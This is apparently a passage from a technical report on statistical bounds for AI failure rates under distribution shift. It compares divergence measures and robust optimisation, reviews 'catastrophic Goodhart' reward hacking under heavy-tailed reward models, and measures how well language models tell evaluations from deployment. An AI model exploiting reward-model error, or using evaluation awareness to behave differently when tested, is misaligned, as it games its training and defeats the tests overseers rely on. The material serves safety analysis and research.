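The factor comes from a step in the proof of Pinsker's inequality that replaces 1/(x(1 − x)) by 4 everywhere, although the expression is always above 80 between 10⁻⁶ and 0.012. Total variation has to cover every event, including those that half of all requests satisfy, and the probability of such an event can change by 0.22 under this KL limit. The probability of a one-in-a-million event can't change that much, but converting the limit to total variation loses the information needed to rule that out.

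Better testing widens the gap. At p = 10⁻¹², the direct bound falls to 0.0047 while the converted one stays at 0.22. The gap is proportionally even larger for small budgets, because Pinsker's inequality takes a square root. The budget of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats that limits q to 10⁻⁵ converts to a bound of 0.0026, which is about 260 times too high.

Sason and Verdú describe a refinement that replaces the 2 in 2TV² ≤ KL with a larger number when no event has probability near ½ under P. If the only outcomes are failure and success, the number is 13.8, which gives the sharpened Pinsker bound of 0.085 seen earlier. The refinement hardly helps for the full distribution of requests, because there are so many kinds of request that some collection of them will have probability very close to ½.

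The same loss can occur when estimating p. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that Hoeffding's inequality, a common way to get a confidence limit from test results, follows from a KL-based limit by applying Pinsker's inequality. The KL-based limit is much tighter when the observed failure rate is close to zero. From the three million clean tests that support p ≤ 10⁻⁶, Hoeffding's inequality gives only p ≤ 7 × 10⁻⁴, which is 700 times looser even before accounting for distribution shift.

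If an argument needs one simple statement about all events, the hockey-stick divergence E_γ, studied by Sason and Verdú, is a better target than total variation. It is the largest value of Q(A) − γP(A) over all events A, for a chosen factor γ of at least 1. At γ = 1 it is total variation. At larger values of γ, events that are at most γ times as common under Q as under P don't count.

Sason and Verdú prove that, for any γ above 1, E_γ is at most a constant times KL, and they find the best constant. It simplifies to 1/ln t, where t is the solution above 1 of γ ln t = t − 1. Under the KL bound, every event therefore satisfies

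Q(A) ≤ γP(A) + κ/ln t.

This tightens the earlier formula tp + κ/ln t, which used the same t in both terms. For γ = 1,000, t is about 9,119, and with κ = 0.1 the assistant's failure probability is at most 0.0120. The exact worst case is 0.0119, so the bound from this conversion is nearly exact.

### From total variation back to KL

A bound on total variation does not in general imply a bound on KL divergence. If Q puts probability ε > 0 on an outcome that has probability zero under P, and is otherwise proportional to P, then total variation is ε but KL(Q‖P) is infinite, however small ε is.

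Even when no probabilities are zero, KL can be large while total variation is small. Suppose a modified language model gives one fixed 200-token string in one of every thousand answers and otherwise behaves like its base model, which gives that string probability e^(−1000) (5 nats per token). Total variation is then 0.001 and KL is about 1 nat. A longer string would raise KL without changing total variation. Sason and Verdú note that total variation can be arbitrarily small while KL is finite but arbitrarily large.

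A limit on the density ratio rescues the conversion. Suppose Q(x)/P(x) always lies between m and M, with m below 1 and M above it. Binette (2018), in *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, proves that

KL(Q‖P) ≤ TV × (M ln M/(M − 1) − m ln(1/m)/(1 − m)).

(Binette, like Sason and Verdú, writes the divergence with P first, so the letters here are swapped.) KL is the average under P of r ln r, where r is the density ratio. This function is convex, so between r = 1 and r = M it lies below the straight line joining its values at those two points. The line is a multiple of r − 1, and the outcomes where r exceeds 1 contribute exactly the total variation to the average of r − 1 under P. The same argument between m and 1 gives the other term.

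If the ratios lie between ½ and 2 and total variation is 0.1, KL is at most 0.069 nats and, by Pinsker's inequality, at least 0.02. Binette also shows that some pair of distributions attains the upper limit. In the two-outcome example where failures rise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, the KL of 0.0059 equals the limit given by the formula. For chi-squared, the corresponding limit is TV × (M − m).

Anyone who can justify a cap of M already has q ≤ Mp, which is usually a much better bound on rare failures than a KL limit could give. Binette's formula is therefore worth using only if a later step requires KL.

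Another condition is that P gives every outcome at least some probability P_min. Sason and Verdú prove that then

KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1 + 2TV²/P_min).

The derivation uses chi-squared, the sum of (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x). Replacing each denominator with P_min cannot decrease the sum. No single difference |Q(x) − P(x)| exceeds TV, and these differences add up to 2TV, so chi-squared is at most 2TV²/P_min. The result follows because KL is at most ln(1 + χ²).

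This works well for a few broad categories. If the rarest type of request makes up 1% of the test data and the total variation between the mixes of types is 0.01, their KL is at most 0.02 nats. For text, the limit is too loose to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible answers of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less. A total variation of 0.01 then gives a KL limit of more than 1,000 nats, and any limit above 13.8 nats already allows every request to fail. Lowering the limit to 0.1 nats would require a total variation below 3 × 10⁻²³⁶.

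*The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) also calls controlling KL through total variation "fundamentally infeasible" when a learning algorithm chooses from a large discrete space of models, unless something restricts that space. It adds that total variation does not, in general, bound KL in continuous spaces either.

Grouping the answers into categories doesn't help when failures are rare, because failures need their own category and so P_min can't be larger than p. With p = 10⁻⁶ and a total variation of 0.01, the formula gives a KL limit of 5.3 nats, which allows q to reach 0.43. Using the total variation limit directly gives q ≤ 0.010001.

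Knowing the shape of the distributions can also be enough to bound KL using total variation. *FERPO* (2026) considers policies that choose an action from a Gaussian distribution, as is common when actions are continuous quantities such as forces. For two such policies in the same state, any total variation below 1 limits KL in both directions, because a Gaussian can't put a small amount of probability somewhere remote and leave the rest unchanged.

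The proof uses an intermediate Gaussian, the normalised geometric mean of the two policies' densities. Its KL divergences from the two policies sum to at most −2 ln(1 − TV). By an earlier theorem, a small KL divergence between Gaussians in one direction implies a small one in the other, which is enough to bound the KL divergence between the two policies. Extending this bound to a whole task requires a single total variation limit below 1 that holds in every state.

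### Where the other divergences fit

van Erven and Harremoës arrange several of the measures in a chain in which each is at least as large as the one before. The values below are for the example in which failures rise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³.

| Measure | Value | Why it is at least as large as the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the squared Hellinger distance, 2H² | 0.000938 | |
| Rényi divergence, order ½ | 0.000938 | It equals −2 ln(1 − H²), and −ln(1 − x) is at least x |
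| KL(Q‖P) | 0.00591 | Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, and KL has order 1 |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 0.692 | The order rises again |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.998 | The order-2 divergence is ln(1 + χ²), which is at most χ² |

Limiting any measure in the table also limits every measure above it, but not necessarily those below it. Rényi divergences of order above 2 have no fixed position in this ordering relative to chi-squared.

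Total variation is at least H² and at most √(H²(2 − H²)), where H is the Hellinger distance. The upper limit equals √(1 − e^(−D)), where D is the Rényi divergence of order ½. Since D is no larger than the KL divergence, replacing D with KL gives the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, which is therefore a weaker form of the Hellinger bound. A developer who can limit Hellinger distance should convert that limit directly to total variation.

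Each conversion in the chain can loosen the bound considerably, even when the limits look similar. A chi-squared limit of 0.1 keeps the assistant's failure probability q below 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. Converting it to KL gives a limit of ln 1.1, or 0.095 nats, which allows q to reach 0.0114. Pinsker's inequality then converts the KL limit to a TV limit of 0.22. Converting directly from chi-squared to TV gives a somewhat tighter limit of 0.16, because TV is at most ½√χ² when TV is below ½. This is still about 500 times the bound of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ obtained from chi-squared without conversion.

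For a pair of measures without a published formula, Canonne points to a theorem by Harremoës and Vajda. It says that to prove an inequality between any two f-divergences, it is enough to prove it for distributions with two outcomes. The f-divergences include KL, total variation, chi-squared and squared Hellinger distance. A computer can therefore explore the possible values of both measures by trying pairs of p and q, the probabilities that the two distributions give to the first outcome.

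### When conversion is still worth it

One reason to convert from KL to total variation is to combine several shifts. Suppose deployment traffic Q is close to last month's traffic R, which is close to the test data P. Unlike KL, total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so TV(P, Q) is at most TV(P, R) + TV(R, Q). If KL(R‖P) and KL(Q‖R) are each at most 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits each total variation to 0.071, and the probability of any event differs by at most 0.141 between P and Q.

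For a single rare failure, it is better to carry the failure probability through the steps. Starting from p = 10⁻⁶, the first KL limit allows a failure rate of up to 0.0016 under R, and the second then allows up to 0.0099 under Q. The hockey-stick divergence is a compromise, since Sason and Verdú show that its limits also combine. The KL limits here imply that R(A) ≤ 100P(A) + 0.0015 and Q(A) ≤ 5R(A) + 0.0038, so Q(A) is at most 500P(A) plus about 0.0115. This bound is 0.012 for the assistant's failure, and the same formula applies to every other event.

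In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) combine a model's training error with a change in which answers are right. Both quantities are KL divergences or averages of them, but they can't be added directly because they compare different pairs of distributions and KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Federici and colleagues instead add multiples of their square roots. The square of this sum is an upper bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions and the answers in deployment. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their equal mixture, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality. The result gives no guarantee about inputs that never occur in training.

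Conversion can also help when the available KL limit is in the wrong direction. For example, a low training loss limits only KL(P‖Q), but Pinsker's inequality still gives a total variation limit that later steps can use. If we need only the failure probability, the two-outcome inequality again gives a tighter bound than conversion, 0.095 instead of 0.22 at a limit of 0.1 nats. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) sets out this direct method for KL and chi-squared. If the chi-squared divergence is reversed, so that it measures the variance of P(x)/Q(x) under Q, a limit of 0.1 allows q to reach 0.091, nearly 300 times as high as in the usual direction.

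When failures are common, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound only slightly looser than the exact one. If an assistant gives an unhelpful answer to 30% of test requests and KL(Q‖P) is at most 0.1 nats, the exact worst-case rate is 51.5%, and Pinsker's inequality gives 52.4%. The simpler formula seems reasonable in such cases, especially since a total variation limit also applies to the average of any loss between 0 and 1, not just to yes-or-no failures.

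The conversion is also useful for estimates based on reweighted data. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, train a neural network to estimate the density ratio, then use it to reweight training data to represent deployment. They show that if no loss exceeds C in absolute value, errors in the ratio bias the estimated average loss by at most C times the ratio's average absolute error. When the reweighted data form a proper probability distribution, that average error is twice the total variation between the estimated and true deployment distributions. If a developer knew that the KL between these two was at most 0.005 nats, Pinsker's inequality would show that their total variation was at most 0.05. An error of that size might be acceptable in an average satisfaction score, but it would be far larger than a failure rate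 of one in a million.

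## Bounding average loss when some losses are very large

A bound on failure probability doesn't account for how severe each failure is. If one wrong answer wastes a minute of someone's time and another wipes a hospital's records, developers will want to bound the average loss instead, where the loss ℓ is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. The average loss under P is μ, and we want to know how large the average can be under Q.

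This calculation is central to distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research in which planners judge each decision by its average loss under the worst distribution in a stated set. The 2024 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. Today the set often contains every distribution within a chosen divergence of the data. An inner search finds the worst distribution for each decision, and an outer search finds the decision with the lowest worst-case average loss. A safety guarantee for an existing system needs only the inner search.

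### The worst distribution under each budget

Let w be the density ratio Q(x)/P(x). The average loss under Q is the average of wℓ under P, so finding the worst Q means choosing the weights w that maximize this average. The weights can't be negative, they must average 1 under P, and the budget limits how far they can differ from 1.

A total variation budget of δ allows a share δ of the probability to move anywhere. The worst Q takes it from the mildest outcomes and puts it all on the worst outcome. What stays in place is the worst 1 − δ share of the original cases, so the worst average is

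δ × (maximum loss) + (1 − δ) × (average loss in the worst 1 − δ share of cases under P).

The maximum here is over all possible outcomes, including those that P never produces. According to the survey, most papers exclude such outcomes from Q, which can give a strictly smaller answer. A safety case should use the larger answer unless there is a separate reason to exclude them, because a total variation bound doesn't rule them out.

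If the density ratio is at most r, the worst Q gives weight r to the worst 1/r share of cases and drops the rest. The worst average is then simply the average loss in that share, a quantity that finance calls conditional value at risk (CVaR). No other Q does worse. For any threshold τ, the loss is at most τ plus its excess over τ, and the average excess under Q is at most r times the average excess under P. So

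E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τ + r E_P[max(ℓ − τ, 0)],

and the two sides are equal when τ is the loss at which the worst 1/r share begins. If losses are never negative, setting τ = 0 gives the cruder bound rμ.

For a chi-squared budget of c, the increase in average loss is E_P[(w − 1)(ℓ − μ)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of w times the standard deviation σ of the loss, which gives

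E_Q[ℓ] ≤ μ + σ√c.

Equality holds when w − 1 is proportional to ℓ − μ, so the worst-case weights increase linearly with the loss. If this linear rule would make some weights negative, the worst Q instead gives zero weight to the cases with the lowest losses, and the true worst-case average loss is lower than the formula gives.

Under the KL bound, the worst weights rise exponentially. Let Q_λ be the distribution with w = e^(ℓ/λ)/Z, where Z is the average of e^(ℓ/λ) under P and λ is any positive number. For every Q,

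KL(Q‖Q_λ) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[ℓ]/λ + ln Z.

The left side can't be negative, so

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λκ + λ ln E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)].

Every λ gives a valid bound, and the smallest of these bounds is the exact worst case, so we can find it by searching over one number instead of all distributions. For a normally distributed loss, the worst-case average loss is μ + σ√(2κ). At κ = 0.1, this is 0.447 standard deviations above μ, the same shift as in the earlier example.

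The exponential and linear weights come from a single formula. KL and chi-squared each average a convex function φ of the density ratio. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that, for small budgets, the worst-case weights are the inverse of φ's derivative applied to a shifted and rescaled loss. The derivative is a logarithm for KL, which makes the weights exponential in the loss, and linear for chi-squared, which makes the weights linear too. Since an exponential is nearly linear close to zero, a very small KL budget κ behaves like a chi-squared budget of 2κ.

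Rényi budgets lie between KL and the ratio cap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem for any order α above 1. Restated for losses, the worst-case weights are zero below some threshold t and proportional to (ℓ − t)^(1/(α−1)) above it. At order 2, the weights again grow linearly above the threshold. At order 1.1, they grow as the tenth power of ℓ − t, which heavily favours extreme losses. As the order goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, so all cases above the threshold get the same weight, which is the CVaR solution.

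### One set of losses, five budgets

Suppose the assistant's loss is 0 on 90% of test requests, 1 on 9%, 10 on 0.99% and 1,000 on the remaining 0.01%. The average loss is 0.289, and the rarest outcome contributes 0.1 of that.

The table gives the worst average loss when each budget is 0.1. The third column repeats the calculation for a system whose largest loss is a thousand times bigger and a thousand times rarer, so the tested average is still 0.289. The last column gives the condition on the loss that makes the bound finite at every budget of the kind considered here.

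| Measure limited to 0.1 | Worst average, largest loss 1,000 | Worst average, largest loss 1,000,000 | What the loss needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 100 | 100,000 | A maximum |
| KL(P‖Q) | 96 | 95,000 | A maximum |
| KL(Q‖P) | 23 | 9,550 | A finite average of e^(ℓ/λ) for some λ |
| Chi-squared divergence | 3.5 | 100 | A finite variance |
| Log of the maximum density ratio | 0.32 | 0.32 | A finite mean |

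The bounds differ almost entirely because they allow the worst outcome to occur at different rates. Its probability in testing is 0.01%. Total variation lets that rise to about 10%, the KL bound to 2.3%, chi-squared to 0.32%, and the ratio cap of e^0.1 to 0.011%. The exact KL bound on average loss is 22.7, at λ ≈ 184.

The rule for small KL budgets, μ + σ√(2κ), gives 4.8 here, about a fifth of the true worst case, because it is meant for losses much less skewed than these. It becomes accurate to about 2% only when the budget shrinks to a millionth of a nat.

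A developer who already has worst-case failure probabilities can bound average loss without any new optimisation. For each loss level (1, 10 and 1,000 here), the developer multiplies the worst-case probability of reaching that level by the increase from the previous level, then adds the results. Under the KL bound this gives 23.3, only slightly above the exact worst-case average of 22.7, because a single outcome accounts for most of the average loss. The gap can be larger when many levels matter, because the worst Q may differ from one level to another.

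The third column is more worrying for safety. Two systems with the same average loss in testing can differ by a factor of more than 400 in their worst case under the same KL budget. In this example, only the ratio cap gives a worst case that depends on the average loss alone.

For a Rényi budget of order α, Hölder's inequality bounds the average loss whenever |ℓ|^(α/(α−1)) has a finite average. Order 2 requires the square of the loss to have a finite average, and order 1.1 requires the same of its eleventh power. If the loss is lognormal (the exponential of a normal variable), every power of it has a finite average, but e^(ℓ/λ) does not for any λ > 0. Every Rényi budget of order above 1 therefore bounds the average lognormal loss, but no positive KL budget does.

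All of these calculations assume that P is known, but a test of 1,000 random requests would miss the 1,000-point loss about nine times in ten. If the other losses appeared in their true proportions, the KL calculation around that sample would give a worst average of 0.89 instead of 22.7, because KL(Q‖P) is finite only if Q assigns no probability to outcomes absent from the reference data. Even the ratio cap would give 0.21, which is below the true average before any shift. As with failure probabilities, the remedy is to put an upper confidence limit on the chance of an unseen extreme loss and include that outcome in P by hand.

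### Heavy tails defeat any KL budget

In the third column of the table, the KL bound grew along with the largest loss. If losses have no maximum, it may not exist at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens for every heavy-tailed distribution, meaning one where the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Their paper is about rewards, but the mathematics is the same for losses. (It also swaps the letters: their Q is the reference distribution.)

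By their Theorem 1, if P is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M, however large, and any κ > 0, however small, there is a Q whose mean exceeds M and whose KL(Q‖P) is below κ.

The proof builds Q explicitly. Pick a threshold t and a constant c, scale up the cases above t until their total probability is c/t, and scale down the others to compensate. Each case above t has a loss of more than t, so together they add more than c to the average. Because the scaling is uniform on each side of t, the KL divergence equals the two-outcome one, which for large t is at most about

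(c/t) ln(1/P(ℓ > t)).

For a heavy-tailed loss, ln(1/P(ℓ > t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t. The KL divergence therefore approaches zero as t increases, while the extra average loss stays at c or more. Because c can be arbitrarily large, no positive bound on the KL divergence limits the average loss.

The average loss can rise greatly even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the loss exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1, so that its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. Raising the chance of a loss above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴ increases the average to 151.5, with a KL divergence of 0.0031 nats. Raising the chance of a loss above a billion from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻⁷ instead gives the same average, with a KL divergence of only 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ nats. The first shift has a chi-squared divergence of about ten billion. A chi-squared limit of 0.1 would have kept the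 average below 1.78, and a ratio cap of e^0.1 would have kept it to 1.55.

Theorem 2 covers light-tailed losses, for which a bounded KL divergence does bound the mean, and the mean approaches μ as the divergence goes to zero. This follows from the one-parameter formula, which gives a finite bound for any λ with a finite exponential average.

Kwa and colleagues asked whether the usual KL penalty protects against bad reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward model is trained on people's judgements. Most implementations still used that penalty as of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The reward model's score is the answer's true usefulness plus an error. If the score is heavy-tailed under the base model, the construction above applies to whole language models, because some token-by-token policy can reproduce the distribution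 that results from scaling up the probabilities of all texts that score above t.

Such a policy gets an enormous average score with almost no KL divergence from the base model. If true usefulness is light-tailed, the policy's average usefulness also stays close to the base model's, by Theorem 2, so almost all the apparent improvement is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The policy would match the base model in nearly every answer, so a modest sample of its output would look normal. Developers might have more success checking the training logs, where rewards large enough to change the policy would probably stand out.

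### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

The theorem does not establish which rewards are heavy-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts both looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

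Tens of thousands of samples reveal little about outcomes rarer than one in a hundred thousand, and the theorem concerns much rarer ones. The researchers therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the base model, but the base model gave it a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that exploited Starling's error by using this sequence in 1% of answers would raise average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model, though the search may have missed sequences that gain more reward for less divergence.

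That is decent evidence that these two models were not heavy-tailed in the way that matters, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A reward model that scores texts of limited length also has a maximum score, so no real reward model strictly meets the definition of heavy-tailed. The table above suggests that the worst average loss is then finite but may be thousands of times the average measured in testing.

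Kwa and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps. First, Theorem 1 shows that bad low-KL policies exist, but not that training would find them. Second, light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome. The paper's positive result, that usefulness grows without limit as the penalty weakens, also requires the error to be independent of usefulness, which they say seems false in practice. In their counterexample, usefulness is normally distributed, and the error is zero except for answers of middling usefulness, where it is normal with a larger spread. Both are light-tailed, and the error averages zero at every level of usefulness. Yet among answers with extremely high scores, average usefulness falls back to zero, because nearly all of those answers are middling ones with a large positive error.

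This dependence may explain why earlier experiments found that too much optimisation lowered true quality even though reward models appear light-tailed. It also limits what any divergence bound on the error alone can guarantee.

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can change the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. With capped rewards, it would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. The same objection applies to a safety case that caps its loss function to make a KL bound finite. The bound then holds for the capped loss, but it doesn't limit how much worse the capped cases might be.

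### Later work on tails and dependence

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found a similar dividing line by a different method. They model optimisation as keeping only cases whose measured score exceeds a rising threshold, and prove that whether this is useless or harmful for the true goal depends on the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues have matching theorems for the same model, so changing the penalty would not remove every problem with heavy-tailed errors.

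Both sets of results assume that goal and error are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still grows with the score threshold, whatever their correlation. In a second case, constructed for the paper, the goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and large errors tend to come with small values of the goal. If the smallest error is 1, the average goal past a score threshold m falls roughly as m^(−(b−1)), where b is larger for lighter-tailed errors. At m = 100, this average is about 10⁻⁴ for b = 3 and 10⁻⁶ for b = 4, so the lighter tail leads to a lower average goal. This one example shows that measuring the tail of a reward model's error isn't enough to determine how safe the model is to optimise.

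Zhang and colleagues instead limit the Rényi divergence. They prove that a limit on the divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average reward finite if the reward's tails fall at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ), where θ below 1 means a heavy tail. Their bound on the average reward grows as the limit raised to the power 1/θ. The guarantee is more qualitative than numerically useful, because even with a limit of zero it allows the average reward to rise by at least twice the constant that measures the reward's spread.

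They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and used a larger reward model to judge true quality. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each training reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking of answers the same. Under a KL penalty, the judge's score first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base model. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off.

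A second experiment used a naturally occurring heavy tail. The policy searched for token strings, often nonsensical, that a reward model scored abnormally high. With the KL penalty, the target score again climbed while an outside reward model's score rose and then fell. With penalties of orders 2 and 4, the two scores rose together.

These results fit the theory, but they don't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength. All runs used the same penalty coefficient, and the Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so higher orders penalised any given policy at least as heavily. Both experiments used another reward model as the judge, which had errors of its own. How developers choose and enforce such penalties, including chi-squared ones, is a separate question from the bound on average loss.

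### Subgroup shift and the ratio cap

A cap on the density ratio is often too strict to justify, but it holds when deployment draws its users from one part of the test population, such as a single hospital, language or profession, and cases within that part look the same as they did in testing. If that part made up a share s of the test data, no outcome can become more than 1/s times as common. The average loss over the worst s share of test cases (CVaR) then bounds the average loss for every subgroup of at least that size, and nobody has to list the subgroups or label their members to compute it.

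For the assistant, covering every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of test requests requires a ratio cap of 10. The worst 10% of requests are exactly those with a loss above zero, so the worst average loss is 2.89. Other measures need large bounds to cover the same subgroups. Restricting P to a tenth of its cases gives a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and a KL bound of that size allows an average loss of 318. The chi-squared divergence is 9, which allows an average loss of 30. Stating an expected subgroup shift as a KL bound therefore makes the worst-case average loss about 110 times larger.

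A change in the mix of known groups works the same way. In the CLINC data, for example, out-of-scope requests became 2.9 times as common. If nothing else changed, the assistant's average loss could be at most 0.84. But if some requests also became up to twice as common within their group, the cap on how much more common any request could become would double from 2.9 to 5.8, and the 0.84 limit would no longer be guaranteed.

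CVaR is also pessimistic because it treats the requests that happened to go worst as if they were a real group of users. When developers know the groups in advance, they can compute the average loss in each and take the largest. That figure bounds the average loss under any new mix of the groups, even one made up entirely of the worst group, and it is usually well below the CVaR for a group of the same size.

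Training methods use this version as an objective, called group distributionally robust optimisation. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. The method groups problems by how often the model currently solves them in eight attempts, re-sorts them as the model improves, and gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. Using each group's average loss instead of its total stops common easy problems from dominating training.

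The weights rise exponentially with a group's loss. The resulting objective is a soft version of the worst-group loss and, like the KL formula above, takes the logarithm of an average exponential. The exponential is much less dangerous here than it was for individual cases, because it acts on a handful of group averages instead of single extreme losses. On models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reweighting raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 9% to 13% in relative terms, compared with uniform sampling. These results show a gain in ability on standard benchmarks, but they don't test whether the trained models hold up better when the mix of users changes. The method also redraws its groups during training, and these are not the hospitals or languages that a deployment guarantee would have to name.

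## When total variation is the natural measure: replaced cases and tests that tell deployment from training

Total variation gave some of the weakest failure bounds in the earlier comparisons, but it is well suited to situations where developers can estimate how many cases will change and know nothing about what will replace them. It also determines how accurately anyone could tell a deployment case from a test case, so experiments on whether language models recognise tests give evidence about its size.

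### When some cases come from an unknown source

Suppose a share δ of deployment cases comes from a source R that the developers know nothing about, such as attackers or a faulty program that feeds requests to the assistant. The rest still follow P, so

Q = (1 − δ)P + δR.

For any event B, Q(B) − P(B) = δ(R(B) − P(B)). The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the total variation between P and Q is at most δ whatever R is. In the worst case every request from R fails, so q = (1 − δ)p + δ.

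The KL bound can't express this assumption, since KL(Q‖P) is infinite if R can produce a case that P never does. The other direction works, because Q(x) is never less than (1 − δ)P(x). The ratio P(x)/Q(x) therefore never exceeds 1/(1 − δ), and averaging its logarithm under P gives

KL(P‖Q) ≤ −ln(1 − δ).

For tiny p, a limit of κ on KL(P‖Q) gave q ≤ 1 − e^(−κ). If κ = −ln(1 − δ), this becomes q ≤ δ, the same bound as total variation gives.

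Suppose the assistant that fails once in a million test requests is deployed, and one deployment request in 1,000 comes from an attacker. Total variation is then at most 0.001, KL(P‖Q) is at most 0.0010005 nats, and the deployment failure rate q is at most 0.001001. A million deployment requests could include 1,000 failures caused by the attacker and about one from everybody else. If the attacker always sends the same jailbreak, to which P gives probability e^(−1500), KL(Q‖P) is about 1.49 nats. A developer who knew only that figure could guarantee only that q ≤ 0.137, which is 137 times the bound from total variation.

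A total variation limit also covers some shifts that the mixture formula leaves out. The formula assumes that the unknown source displaces ordinary requests at random, while a total variation limit of δ allows someone to choose both which δ share of cases disappears and what replaces it. If a product change eliminates a type of request that made up 0.1% of the tests, total variation can be as low as 0.001, but KL(P‖Q) is infinite because P contains cases that Q lacks.

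The weak point is the value chosen for δ. Attackers who succeed will probably send more requests, so last month's share of abusive traffic may underestimate next month's. A cap on how many requests unverified accounts can send would be a firmer basis for δ.

### What a guesser's accuracy reveals

Imagine a guesser who sees one case, which comes with even odds from testing or from deployment, and must name the source. Let B be the set of cases that the guesser labels "deployment". The guess is right with probability

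½Q(B) + ½(1 − P(B)) = ½ + ½(Q(B) − P(B)).

The difference Q(B) − P(B) is at most the total variation, so no guesser is right with probability greater than (1 + TV)/2. Answering "deployment" exactly when Q(x) exceeds P(x) achieves this bound. Randomized strategies average over different sets B, so they can't do better.

If a guesser is right with probability a, total variation must be at least 2a − 1. An accuracy reliably below one half is also evidence of a difference, since reversing the answers would turn 40% into 60%. But a poor guesser doesn't show that total variation is small, because a better one may exist.

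Rare failures can become much more common in deployment even when the best possible guesser scores near chance at telling deployment from training. In the attacker example, that guesser is right at most 50.05% of the time, yet failures may be a thousand times more common. For total variation alone to guarantee that q is at most 10⁻⁵, the best guesser would have to be right no more than 50.00045% of the time.

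The identity also covers only one case at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses a counting argument to show how quickly evidence builds up over n independent cases from the same source. If an event's probability differs by δ between two sources, counting how often it occurs shows that the total variation between n cases from one source and n from the other is at least 1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2). With δ = 0.1, the best test may be only 55% accurate with one case, but it is more than 99% accurate with 1,000. An AI agent that remembers earlier sessions could combine evidence in this way to tell deployment from training.

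Many experiments report AUROC instead of accuracy. This is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen test case a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen deployment case, with ties counting as half. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives the tight limit

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

To see why, note that P and Q share a common part with weight 1 − TV. With probability (1 − TV)², both cases come from that part, and then no judge can order them better than a coin flip. Even if the judge is always right otherwise, AUROC is at most 1 − ½(1 − TV)², which is the same expression. Rearranging gives

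TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

The same argument applies to a judge who sees one case of each kind side by side and says which one is the test. Treating either figure as single-case accuracy would overstate the distance.

### How well language models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell evaluation from deployment. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025 by showing nine leading models transcripts of conversations and asking whether each transcript came from an evaluation. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the experiment used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which use tools to carry out tasks.

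Li and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with 746 newer transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment, and twelve models as judges. A question that works well for one model can perform close to chance for another, so they picked up to five questions for each judge from a list of 20. A transcript's score was the share of these questions that the judge answered with "evaluation". AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

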